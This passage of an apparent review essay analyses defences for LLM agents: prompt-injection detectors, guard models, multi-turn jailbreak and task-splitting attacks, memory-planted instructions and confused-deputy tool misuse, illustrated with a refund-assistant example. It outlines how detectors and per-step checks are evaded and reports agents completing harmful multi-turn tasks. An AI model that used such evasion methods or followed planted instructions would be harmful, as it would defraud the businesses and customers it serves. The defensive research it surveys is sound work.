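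The source authorisation condition has no effect in the combined definition. The definition requires H_a = 1, and it states source authorisation as "the source is authenticated, or H_a = 1", so anything that meets the first requirement also meets the second. This conflicts with one of the framework's own examples, in which text on a recipe website determines which payment card a shopping agent uses. The purchase serves the user's objective, so the formula would allow it, although the accompanying discussion calls it a violation. The framework is meant to let agents follow harmless outside instructions, such as an oven temperature, but the formula does not distinguish those from the choice of payment card.

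The flaw does not affect the case of the stranger's refund. In the framework's terms, that request makes the assistant a confused deputy, because the graph permits the assistant, but not the stranger, to act on order 1042. A check can settle this case with a verified identity and a permission record, which ordinary software already handles. The two coat returns are harder, because the shop's records may not show what the customer did with the coat. The missing context therefore consists of facts that a check could look up if it had access and judgements that it would have to estimate.

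Siu and colleagues derived their four properties from attacks described in 87 papers, and they do not claim that the set is complete. Their framework covers one agent acting for one user.

### How much the missing facts matter

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) measures the difference between checking visible content and checking records. Its benchmark has 120 workplace tasks, half of them risky, and all of the users are honest. In one task, a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the files, "Team Reference Sheet", is restricted to managers and human resources, but nothing the assistant reads mentions the restriction.

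Five models attempted every task, and human reviewers found violations in 304 of the 600 runs. The researchers then applied two checks to the same runs. One searched visible content for patterns such as sums of money and words about pay. The other, Sentinel, could consult a database of facts such as each document's permitted audience and each contact's status.

| | Content check | Check with records |
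|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 122 of 304 (40%) | 267 of 304 (88%) |
| False alarms | 5 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 68.8% | 93.0% |

Access to the records more than doubled the number of violations caught without adding false alarms. But the comparison favours Sentinel, because the benchmark was designed to keep the decisive facts out of the text and its database is complete, which is true of few companies' databases. The content check is also a short list of patterns, and Wu and Gong do not claim that it matches commercial products. A better content check would probably have caught more than 40%, but it could not have found a restriction that isn't in the content.

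### Rare abuse and false alarms

Even a detector that could recognise abuse from its text can produce mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose the shop's assistant receives one million requests, of which 100 are abusive, and the detector catches 95% of abusive requests but also flags 1% of honest ones. It flags 95 abusive requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,094 alerts is real.

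If b is the share of requests that are abusive, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

db / (db + f(1 − b)).

Because b is so small here, the false-alarm rate largely determines the result:

| Case | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
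| 10,000 abusive requests instead of 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes an alert about nine times as likely to be correct, while perfect detection barely improves those odds. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this point about software that watches computer networks for intruders, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance.

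The figure of 100 abusive requests in a million is an assumption. As the last row shows, the same detector's alerts would be much more useful to a shop with a serious fraud problem. At the assumed rate, blocking every flagged request would turn away almost 10,000 honest customers, while spending five minutes reviewing each alert would take about 840 hours.

A detector is also unlikely to catch 95% of business-logic abuse. If the abusive requests are worded just like honest ones, it flags both at the same 1% rate and catches about one of the 100 abusive requests.

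False alarms can affect a larger share of an agent's tasks than of its tool results, because a single task may involve several results and a flag on any of them can stop the task. Liu measured this by replaying the correct tool calls from existing agent benchmarks, with no attacks inserted. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the harmless results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, which would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks.

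### Detectors on unfamiliar text

Published detection rates often come from tests that resemble the detector's training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) examined how much this inflates those rates. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, which included jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and harmless messages. Fomin trained probes on the internal activity of four language models and tested the probes in two ways.

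The usual method mixes the datasets, trains the probe on most of the mixture and tests it on the rest, so the probe has already been trained on texts from every source. Fomin instead trains on all the datasets except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. This is closer to using a detector on a new application.

Fomin scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under the usual method and 0.912 on a new dataset. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

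Individual results differ much more than the averages do. Accuracy fell by 25.4 points on one dataset and by only 1.2 on another. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of one set of injections aimed at agents, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. A team that picked a detector by its average score would have little idea how it would do on the team's own traffic.

One likely cause is that the probes learned to recognise which dataset a text came from. Eleven of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was enough to label their texts correctly. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But removing 14 features that seemed to work as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim to have proved the cause. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers generalise also failed to close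 the gap.

Liu found a similar pattern in released products. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. In both cases, Liu set the threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate. Familiarity with the input format helped on BIPIA, because PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from that benchmark. The training data also included most of the attacks from a third collection, but only as short prompts. This did not help PIGuard catch the same attacks when Liu placed them inside tool results. It caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of the ones that weren't.

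Detectors can also block harmless text that is unlike their training data. One detector that Shire and Kim tested scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct, when the test data resembled its training data. But it blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics. For the three detectors Shire and Kim trained, no threshold reduced false alarms on those prompts to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so an ordinary shop should expect fewer false alarms, but a detector might still block a customer who reports a suspicious email.

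Detectors also catch fewer injections when the injections are phrased in the vocabulary of the document that carries them. In *Blind Spots in the Guard*, Pai (2026) reports that the detection rate fell from 93.8% to 9.7% with Llama 3.1 8B as the detector and from 100% to 55.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught none of these injections.

All of these studies test detectors on the kinds of attack the detectors were designed to catch, mostly injections and jailbreaks. The results are indirect evidence about business-logic abuse, which may contain no injected instruction.

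### Cheap protection against crude attacks

Detectors can still be useful. The best performer in Liu's study, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in a test built on τ-bench, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. At its default threshold, it flagged no harmless results in AgentDojo and 0.7% in τ-bench. Its developers had trained it on inputs that look like tool results. Liu searched the public datasets used for training and found none of the test attacks. The detector has 308 million parameters, and a team can install it without changing the agent or its model.

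Liu used only attacks that were already public, so the detection rates are upper limits for attackers who adapt to the detector. But many attackers probably don't adapt, and a cheap filter that removes most crude attempts is worth having. Earlier detectors disrupted ordinary tasks more. Siu and colleagues cite the original AgentDojo study, in which a detector cut successful attacks by 86% but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

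It is less clear how much a detector adds to a model that already resists crude attacks. If a model follows 2% of standard injected commands, in line with the tests by Ye and colleagues, and a detector misses 17.8% of those commands, the two together would let through about 0.4%, provided their failures are independent. Their failures may well be correlated, because both may rely on having learned what common attacks look like, so an unusual attack could get past both. The detector is probably most valuable in front of a cheaper, weaker model.

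Liu recommends using detectors as a filter alongside defences built into the system, not in place of them. In the shop's case, a detector might stop an outside seller's crude instruction in an order note, but it would not stop a stranger's politely worded refund request.

### Giving a detector the application's context

More ambitiously, developers could give a detector the shop's rules, the customer's identity, the order record and the proposed tool call, as well as the text. Models that judge behaviour against supplied rules are usually called guard models. An organisation can change what a guard model forbids by editing the rules, without training a new model. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard model for agents, and illustrates why it needs the policy with two cases in which the request, the tool call and the result are identical and only the policy differs. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests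 whether guard models can apply policies whose rules depend on one another.

This answers the argument from context only if the guard gets the facts as well as the rules. Wu and Gong gave agents general company rules but withheld facts such as which file was restricted. The violation rate on the risky tasks fell from 95.3% to a still high 40.7%. A guard that has the 30-day rule but not the order date has the same problem.

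*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, presents a guard that receives the user's request, the proposed call, the policy, the relevant system state before the action, and a description of the tool. A detector that looked only for forbidden tools would have missed every violation in the paper's tests, because the agent was allowed to use the tool but broke a condition on its use, for example by exceeding a transfer limit or opening someone else's record.

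An agent with the policy in its instructions still carried out a violation in 14.8% of the test episodes designed to cause one. Two general-purpose models acting as separate guards, GPT-6-luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, let violations through in 16.6% and 10.5% of those episodes, respectively. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task let violations through in 8.2%, but also blocked a call in 7.5% of the legitimate episodes. On scenarios from groups left out of its training, it let violations through in 7.9% of the episodes designed to cause them and blocked a call in 5.9% of the legitimate ones.

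These are good results for a hard test, in which half of the episodes were violations. At the same rates, the detector would stop about 92 of the 100 abusive requests in the shop's million and interfere with about 75,000 honest ones. Real customers' requests would often be easier to judge than the test cases, so the actual number of false alarms could be much lower, but it would have to fall a long way for the detector to be practical.

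A guard's mistakes can also resemble those of the agent it supervises. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes guards that had a $200 refund limit in their context and correctly allowed a larger refund that a manager had approved. They then misread the context and allowed a second large refund that had no approval, and some of their summaries recorded both refunds as approved by the manager.

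At this point the guard has become an authorisation check, because its answer determines whether the call may run. Unlike a conventional check, it relies on a model that sometimes gets the decision wrong. Checking the stranger's request only requires comparing two account numbers, which ordinary code can do without a model's errors.

To build their test, Shang and colleagues wrote each rule as executable code and kept only cases on which the code could give a definite verdict, so a conventional check already existed for these rules. They acknowledge that they did not compare their guard with complete checks of this kind. They argue for the guard on the grounds that many companies have policies written only in ordinary language. *AgenTest* (2026) makes a similar observation about agents in general.

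That is a practical reason to use a guard until someone writes the code, but a weak reason to leave the code unwritten. Checks in code can block many improper calls. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, blocked 572 calls for authorisation failures, its largest category. Of these, 268 acted on something that did not belong to the customer, as in the stranger's refund.

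Code enforces only the rules that somebody wrote, and a missing comparison was enough to expose accounts at Meta. Code can also be too strict. In one of LEANGUARD's tests, 13% of the calls it blocked used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands, so it blocked them whether or not they were harmful. Developers can find and fix such a mistake in code and expect the fix to hold for every later request, but they can be less certain of this after retraining a model.

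The case for a guard model is strongest when applying a rule requires judgement. The shop can enforce rules about ownership, dates and amounts in code, but its database doesn't record whether the kettle in a photograph broke in transit or because the customer dropped it. For that decision, the shop can use a model's estimate, a person's estimate, or a simpler rule that needs neither.

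## Attacks spread over many turns or steps

The detectors described so far mostly judge one message or one tool result at a time. An attacker can also spread an attack out so that even an accurate detector would pass each piece. Researchers call most such attacks "multi-turn", where a turn is one exchange between the user and the agent, but the term covers four different methods: gradual persuasion, repeated attempts, splitting a forbidden task into permitted parts, and influence that persists in memory. These methods work for different reasons, so a defense against one can be useless against another.

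### Four kinds of attack

Gradual persuasion works on the model. A customer whose kettle is 45 days old might spend several messages getting the refund assistant to agree that the courier was slow and that this case is unusual before asking for the money. The last message may contain little more than "please go ahead". A check on that message alone doesn't cover what the assistant has already conceded, and the earlier messages contain no forbidden request.

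Repeated tries need no build-up. The customer asks, gets a refusal and starts a new conversation. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.64.

This matches the earlier result for 20 tries at 5% each, because the number of tries multiplied by each try's chance of success is 1 in both cases. The customer can therefore offset a tenfold cut in the assistant's error rate by making about ten times as many tries. A check on the fiftieth request also has no record of the previous 49.

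An attacker who splits a forbidden action into permitted steps doesn't need the model to make a mistake at any of them. Suppose a shop limits each customer to $300 in refunds a month and requires a manager's approval for any refund of $200 or more. A customer asks for three $150 refunds in one month, on three recent orders. Each is too small to need approval, but the third brings the total to $450. That request can be identical to the first except for the order number, so only the running total shows that it breaks a rule. *STAC* (2025) tests agents on chains of tool calls that are dangerous together although each call is harmless by itself.

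An attacker's influence can also persist in an agent's memory or in the records it works with. A customer might get the assistant to save a note saying that a manager has waived the 30-day limit, then ask for a refund a month later in a new conversation. Checking each message separately can miss the attack, because the first doesn't ask for money and the second looks like an ordinary request. In their survey *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) warn that persistent context can turn a small compromise into the failure of a whole task.

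Changes to a system can persist between steps, just as text can. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* proposes that an agent's own actions can move a system into a state where further risky actions become more likely. For example, if the refund assistant has changed the email address on an account, every later confirmation goes to the new address.

A better model should help against persuasion and repeated tries, since both depend on the model eventually giving a wrong answer. It helps less against splitting if the model has no access to the total.

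### Tool-using agents over several turns

In *Unsafer in Many Turns* (first released in February 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues tested how much harder it is for agents to refuse a harmful task when it is split across several turns. They collected 365 harmful tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks, that involved a file system, a web browser, a database, the note-taking service Notion or a command terminal. Each task began as a single direct instruction, which a language model then rewrote as a sequence of two to seven turns with the same harmful result.

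About 70% of the rewritten tasks in MT-AgentRisk hide the harmful act behind an added layer, and the rest split it into parts. Some tasks store part of the attack in the computer's state, where it takes effect on a later turn. The benchmark therefore mainly tests disguise, splitting and persistence. It hardly tests persuasion or repeated tries, because the sequences are written in advance and the main results come from one run per task.

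All six models carried out more of the harmful tasks in multi-turn form than as direct instructions, and the average rise was 16 percentage points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest rise, from about 45% to 72%. GPT-5.2 rose by 14 points to 51%, the lowest multi-turn rate Li and colleagues highlight. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest rise, at 8.8 points, but it had already carried out about 80% of the direct instructions and had little room to rise. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the runs and agreed with human graders 93.5% of the time.

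The rewritten tasks take more turns and are better disguised, so the 16-point difference reflects both changes. A smaller experiment on 70 tasks gives some evidence that length matters on its own. Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out more of the attacks when Li and colleagues inserted unrelated, harmless tasks between the turns of an attack. Dividing the harmful task itself into more turns had a larger effect.

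Their defence, ToolShield, prepares an agent before it uses a new tool. The agent reads the tool's documentation, writes test cases in which the tool could do harm, and runs them in an isolated environment. It then summarises the results as a list of safety lessons that stays in its context. ToolShield reduced attack success by 18.6 to 49.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest drop was for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 72% to 22%. With the lessons in its context, that model refused none of 170 harmless tasks and completed 94.1% of them, compared with 95.3% without the lessons. LlamaFirewall, a package of detectors that screens prompts and execution, lowered attack success by only 3 points on a sample of 100 tasks.

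*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) later found that ToolShield reduced average attack success on the same benchmark from 84% to 55%, close to the average cut of 30 points that Li and colleagues had reported. A newer defence called DART, which intervenes only when a task drifts towards harm, reduced it to 25% but scored lower on useful work, at 85% compared with 91%. Attacks still succeeded too often against both defences for a business to rely on either to protect anything valuable.

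### Persuasion or just more tries?

An attack over a long conversation can succeed because earlier turns make the model more likely to comply, or because the attacker gets more tries. Defenders have reason to examine the whole conversation in the first case and to count attempts in the second. Most of the evidence comes from jailbreaks of chat models, not from agents with tools.

One finding is that multi-turn jailbreaks behave much like repeated sampling of single-turn ones. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, credits it to Yang and colleagues and gives their curve for the success rate after k attempts:

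S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck)

A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, B is the distance below the ceiling at k = 0, and c determines how quickly that distance shrinks. Independent tries with a fixed chance p are a special case, with A = B = 1 and c = −ln(1 − p). For p = 2%, c is about 0.02. A ceiling below 1 would mean that some requests never succeed, however often the attacker tries. GPT-4o resisted every try in some of the airline cases from Nakash and colleagues, which hints at such a ceiling.

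Many processes with diminishing returns produce similar curves, including persuasion that works within a few turns or not at all, so a good fit to this curve does not prove that attackers are merely resampling. Comparing attacks with the same number of attempts is more informative.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published multi-turn attacks under the same limits on turns and retries. Some lost much of their advantage under these limits. Sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could also do about as well as elaborate methods for inventing new strategies. Both results suggest that the number of attempts explains part of the reported success. But each sample was a multi-turn conversation, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from the conversation itself.

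*MultiBreak* (2026) found that, with one attempt allowed per attack, multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn attacks with similar aims. If multi-turn attacks worked only by giving the attacker more tries, they would have had no such advantage. However, a separate system wrote the single-turn prompts, so differences in prompt quality may explain part of the gap.

In October 2026, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of a successful conversation the attacker still needs once it has worked. They removed the earliest messages and replayed the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation where the model generated new replies. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that gets the attack as far as before:

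H = min{k : v′_k ≥ v − ε}

Here v is the score a judge gave the original attack, v′_k is the score after replaying only the last k messages, and ε is the tolerated loss. Dividing H by the original number of turns gives the share of the history that was needed. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, the average share was 0.51, or about 2.6 of the five messages. For two-turn attacks, it was 0.73 with one attack method and 0.68 with another, so more than half of the attacks with each method worked with the last message alone.

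The two findings agree in part. If each message were a separate try and success depended only on its wording, the last message would be enough, and the share of turns needed in a five-turn attack would be 0.2. If the attack needed its whole build-up, the share would be 1. The measured share is 0.51, so many turns are dispensable, as the resampling account suggests, but the attacker usually needs more than one message.

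Wei and colleagues gave failed attacks five more turns against six models. With one attack method, continuing from the full conversation raised the success rate by 8.8 points on average, while restarting from a shortened history raised it by 17.4 points. Old messages can evidently hinder an attack, which weighs against the idea that attackers steadily build up trust.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of these results. The removed messages may have helped the attacker discover what to ask later, so a short horizon doesn't mean a short attack was easy to find. The horizon also depends on the judge's scores. Because the model's replies vary, a lucky replay can make the horizon look shorter than it is. The measured attacks had at most five turns. Two of the three researchers also worked on *MT-JailBench*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

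The finding also doesn't apply to every attack on an agent. In a chat, an earlier message matters only through its effect on the model, but an agent's earlier turns can also change files, accounts and balances. In the shop, the third $150 refund breaks the monthly limit only if the first two have already been issued.

*Helpful to a Fault* tested agents directly, using a planned series of steps and follow-up messages that adapted to the agent's replies. Agents completed substantially more illicit tasks than they did with single prompts or with multi-turn chat attacks modified for agents. The study treats the time until the first success as a random variable, as medical researchers do with survival times. This could help to separate the two explanations, because persuasion would raise the chance that a given request succeeds on the next turn, while independent tries would leave it unchanged.

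Limiting the number of attempts should help a business under either explanation, because persuasion also takes multiple turns. The limit works only if it counts attempts across all of a customer's conversations.

### When the system splits the request itself

In some systems, a model called an orchestrator splits one request into subtasks and passes them to other agents, so an attacker may not have to divide up a forbidden task themselves. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, studies cases where each subtask looks routine but the plan as a whole breaks company policy.

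One study tested 14 requests in finance, information security and human resources, all phrased as normal office work. In one, the plan was to retrieve customer records, reformat them and publish them to an outside dashboard service without the required data-protection approval. Ten of the 14 requests (71%) produced plans that violated policy, although every subtask passed six families of classifiers.

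The detailed results are less striking. Only two of the six classifiers counted towards whether a subtask "passed". Another, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks, but also 7 of 24 subtasks in harmless plans. PromptGuard flagged 11 of the 14 plans, but also all eight harmless plans. None of the classifiers distinguished the attacks well, but not all of them let every subtask through. The scenario-by-scenario results also mark one of the ten successes as visible within a single subtask. Without it, the result is 9 of 14, or 64%.

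#### What the proof shows

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that better checks on single subtasks cannot solve the problem. They define a plan's fragmentation score as

FS = 1 − (the highest score any classifier gives any subtask).

The paper's first theorem states that a plan gets past every classifier with threshold τ exactly when FS is greater than 1 − τ. By the definition of FS, this condition means that the highest score is below τ, which is also the definition of getting past the classifiers. The second theorem states that a plan can be unsafe even when every subtask is rated safe. This also follows from the definitions, because a case counts as an attack only if the classifiers pass all its subtasks and a separate checker rejects the plan.

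The proof shows that a system that looks only at individual subtask scores when deciding what to block cannot stop a plan whose subtasks all score below the threshold. This does not support the claim that "no per-subtask classifier upgrade can close the gap", because an upgraded classifier would give different scores.

The study's own results suggest that better checks on individual steps could help. Ahad and colleagues describe the attacks as "scope-emergent, not step-invisible". A language model asked to look for violations in individual steps found one in each of the 14 scenarios. In 12 of them, the model that scored plans against policy gave at least one subtask, judged on its own, 4 out of 5, the threshold for counting a plan as a violation.

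The argument from context does support the narrower claim that a check without the monthly total can't allow the first $150 refund and block the third, however good its classifier is.

#### Missing policy or missing plan?

The proposed plan checker examined the whole plan and had to cite the company policy clause that the plan violated. The classifiers were general-purpose products that neither saw the whole plan nor knew the company's policies. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the checker's advantage came from examining the whole plan and how much came from having the policies.

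The checker's perfect detection rate is also partly due to how successful attacks were defined. A scenario counted as a successful attack only if this checker rejected the plan, so it could not miss one. The checker correctly passed all eight harmless plans, but with so few, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 31% at the 95% confidence level.

Fixed rules about where data may go provide better evidence, because the study did not use them to define success. They flagged nine of the ten successful attacks and none of the eight harmless plans. They flagged none of the subtasks individually. This modestly supports checking plans as a whole, but the study was small and used prompted models to simulate the agents.

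### Detectors that score whole conversations

A conversation-level detector has to combine evidence from many messages, and the method it uses determines which attacks it misses. Suppose a detector scores six messages 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and blocks anything that reaches 0.7. The scores rise steadily, but their average is 0.35, so averaging them would not trigger a block.

A detector that averages message scores will miss an attack if no single message is suspicious enough to trigger it, because an average can never exceed the highest score in it. As Corll proves, twenty messages that each score 0.5 have the same average as one, so repeated attempts don't raise the score. This remains true if later messages count for more. Harmless messages at the start pull the average down, which makes the attack even harder to detect.

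A running total solves this problem, since it reaches 2.1 in the example, far above the threshold. But the detector can then block honest customers in long conversations, because innocent messages rarely score exactly zero. If an honest customer's messages average 0.02, the total reaches the threshold of 0.7 at the 35th message.

If a single flagged message is enough to stop a conversation, long conversations are also more likely to be stopped by mistake. The risk grows with each message, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt. With a 1% chance of a false alarm on each message, and independent errors, an honest conversation of 30 messages has a 26% chance of being stopped.

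CUSUM, a standard statistical method, adds up only each score's deviation from the expected value. This reduces the penalty for long conversations, but it misses abuse that scores no higher than ordinary conversation.

#### Peak and accumulated scores

Corll's formula starts with the highest score of any message. It adds 0.45 times the share of messages that match a suspicious pattern, plus bonuses for a variety of patterns, rising scores and near-identical repeated messages. A conversation of four messages that each score 0.5 for the same pattern gets 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, above the threshold of 0.7, while the average stays at 0.5. Because the formula uses the share of suspicious messages rather than their number, a conversation does not gain points just for being long.

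The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. But using a share brings back some of the weakness of an average, and in 15 of the 54 missed attacks, harmless openings diluted the suspicious messages. The formula caught none of a separate set of attacks that escalated gradually in innocuous language, which Corll treated as a different problem and left out of the main results. It relies on recognisable phrases, and no way of combining scores can recover evidence missing from the individual scores.

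*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score the risk of the current message from 1 to 5. Warnings from earlier in the conversation add to this score, but they have less weight when the current message is already risky. THRD adds a further penalty if the combined score has not fallen over three turns. In tests on two small models, it cut the success rate of X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, from at least 87% to 4% or less.

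Ma and colleagues argue that tracking history is necessary. Their more persuasive evidence is a comparison with PROACT, a single-message defence that they applied to every turn. X-Teaming still succeeded against PROACT in 24–67% of cases. Another multi-turn attack, Tempest, succeeded in only about 3%, so a detector can recognise some long attacks by checking one message at a time. Ma and colleagues also report that more than 70% of the attacks triggered their first refusal on the second turn or later, but this is weaker evidence because a check on single messages might also have refused on the second turn.

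Once THRD refuses a message, it refuses everything that follows in the conversation. This stops an attacker from trying again, but a single mistaken refusal also locks out an honest customer. Ma and colleagues measured false refusals on single prompts and found that the rate rose from 9.6% to 12.4% for one model and from 16.0% to 18.8% for the other. These tests don't measure how often an honest conversation of 20 or 30 messages would end in a lockout.

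#### Models that process the history

Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler trained a detector that first makes a numerical summary of each turn (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, 2026). A second network then compares the summaries and can go back to the individual words. In a test on 14,038 conversations, of which 42% were jailbreaks, the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations.

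Hu and colleagues also tested a version that averaged the turn summaries, which caught only 75.6% of attacks and flagged 4.6% of the safe conversations. Both versions used the same type of network to encode each turn, so this is good evidence that averaging loses information about how the turns relate. A version that compared summaries without going back to the words caught 90.8% of attacks but raised the false alarm rate to 5.1%. Hu and colleagues say it was also sensitive to harmless instructional conversations whose structure resembled an attack.

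The detector keeps only the last 24 turns, and at most 256 tokens of each. Test conversations had up to 102 turns, so the detector doesn't process "the whole history" of the longest ones. An instruction that a customer planted early in such a conversation would be dropped before the detector produced its result.

If only 100 in a million conversations were abusive, as in the earlier example, the detector would flag 92 of the abusive ones and about 28,000 honest ones. Hu and colleagues deliberately included harmless conversations that resembled attacks, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms.

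#### Behavioural features

Banks have long looked for fraud in patterns of behaviour, such as a burst of payments to a new recipient. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. Its detector calculates 42 features of the interaction so far, including repeated attempts, recent high-risk tool calls, unfamiliar email recipients and the number of turns between opening a sensitive file and sending something outside. A set of decision trees turns these features into a risk score before the agent acts.

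The researchers generated 12,000 interactions from templates, and half of those in the test set were adversarial. The feature-based detector stopped 92% of the test attacks before they did harm. A classifier that used the last three turns stopped 77%, and one limited to the current message and any outside content stopped 15%. The feature-based detector took 4.6 milliseconds per check, compared with about 43 for the other two.

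This approach has an advantage against business-logic abuse because it can use the agent's actions as well as the customer's messages. A shop could use the number of refunds this month as a feature even when every message is polite and ordinary.

### How far synthetic conversations support the claims

The four detectors differ in where their test data came from, and this affects which of their results deserve confidence.

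| Detector | Attacks caught or stopped | False alarms | Attack data | Harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corll | 90.8% | 1.2% of conversations | Mostly assembled from single prompts | Mostly real chats |
| Ma and colleagues | At least 96% | 12.4% and 18.8% of single prompts | Automated attacks on two small models | Single test prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | 92.1% | 2.8% of conversations | Published collections and synthetic chats | Published collections and synthetic chats |
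| Yu and colleagues | 92% | About one alert in ten | Templates | Templates |

These percentages can't be used to rank the detectors, because each was tested on different attacks. Corll's false-alarm rate is more credible than the detection rate, because nearly all the harmless conversations were real exchanges with ChatGPT, while nearly all the attacks were assembled from sentences sorted into the same categories the detector looks for.

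Hu and colleagues trained and tested their detector on several of the same collections of harmless chats and some of the same types of synthetic attack. They removed conversations with matching messages, but two conversations can follow the same pattern without sharing a message. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.7, which caught 78.3%, therefore favours their detector, which they had trained on material similar to the test data.

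The problem is most serious for Yu and colleagues. They used four attack templates and labelled an interaction adversarial if it ended in an unsafe event, such as reading a sensitive file and sending data outside. One of the detector's features measures the distance between these two actions, so the detector was partly learning the rule that had produced its labels. The researchers themselves call the failure of the single-turn classifiers "a property of the corpus design", because they had deliberately spread the signal over several turns.

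Their experiment shows that a fast classifier can recognise a known pattern across an agent's actions, but not from a single message. It can't show how many real attacks follow the four templates, or how often honest work does. An employee who opens a confidential contract and emails it to the company's outside lawyer performs the same two actions as a thief. The false-alarm rate depends on how common such legitimate cases are, which can be measured only from records of ordinary use.

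Even an excellent detector may miss an attack if it examines each conversation separately. A customer can request the three $150 refunds in three conversations on different days, so that each conversation contains one proper refund. The shop's payment records already hold the customer's total, so the shop can enforce a monthly limit on each customer's refunds without judging any of the conversations.

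## Tool misuse beyond the user's permissions

A monthly refund limit is one of many limits on a user that depend on facts outside the conversation. For any tool call, three questions separate the ways an agent can exceed them:

1. Does the agent hold the permission? This depends on what its account or credentials allow.
2. Does the person served hold it? The shop may let its assistant refund any order, but each customer is entitled only to certain refunds.
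3. Did that person ask for this action?

| Agent holds it | Person holds it | Person asked | Result | Case at the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary use | A customer gets a refund on last week's broken kettle |
| Yes | No | Yes | Confused deputy | A stranger asks for a refund on order 1042, and the assistant pays it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Hijacked agent, or one that oversteps | A customer asks for a refund, and the assistant also changes the account's email address |
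| Yes | No | No | Hijacked agent, or one that oversteps, with authority the customer lacks | While dealing with the kettle, the assistant refunds someone else's order |
| No | Either | Either | Refusal, unless the check is faulty | The assistant requests a $500 refund that no manager has approved |

An outside seller may have hijacked the agent and caused the email change by planting an instruction in an order note. The agent may also have overstepped with no attacker involved, by mistaking the old address for a typing error and correcting it. The account record would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to trace the call back to the text that caused it, which Siu and colleagues consider an open problem.

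An overly broad permission has no row of its own because it exists before the agent makes any call. One example is an assistant that can change email addresses while handling a refund. Removing that permission changes the first answer to "no", so the system refuses the email change whether a seller's note or the assistant's own mistake caused the request.

Reducing the assistant's permissions does less to stop a stranger from getting a refund on someone else's order. The assistant must be able to refund order 1042 for the customer who placed it, so the shop can't remove that permission. Instead, the shop has to make the permission depend on which customer the assistant is serving.

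The three answers are the same for a customer who gets a refund on their own 45-day-old order as for the stranger. In both cases, the assistant has authority that the requester lacks, and the cases differ only in which rule denies the requester that authority. The same call can therefore be both business-logic abuse and a case of the confused deputy. Meta's account-recovery assistant, which sent reset links to people with no right to them, belongs in the same row.

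### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.

The company's engineers also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used. They had the compiler write them to a file in SYSX, and gave the compiler a "home files license" that let it write to any file in its own directory.

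Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

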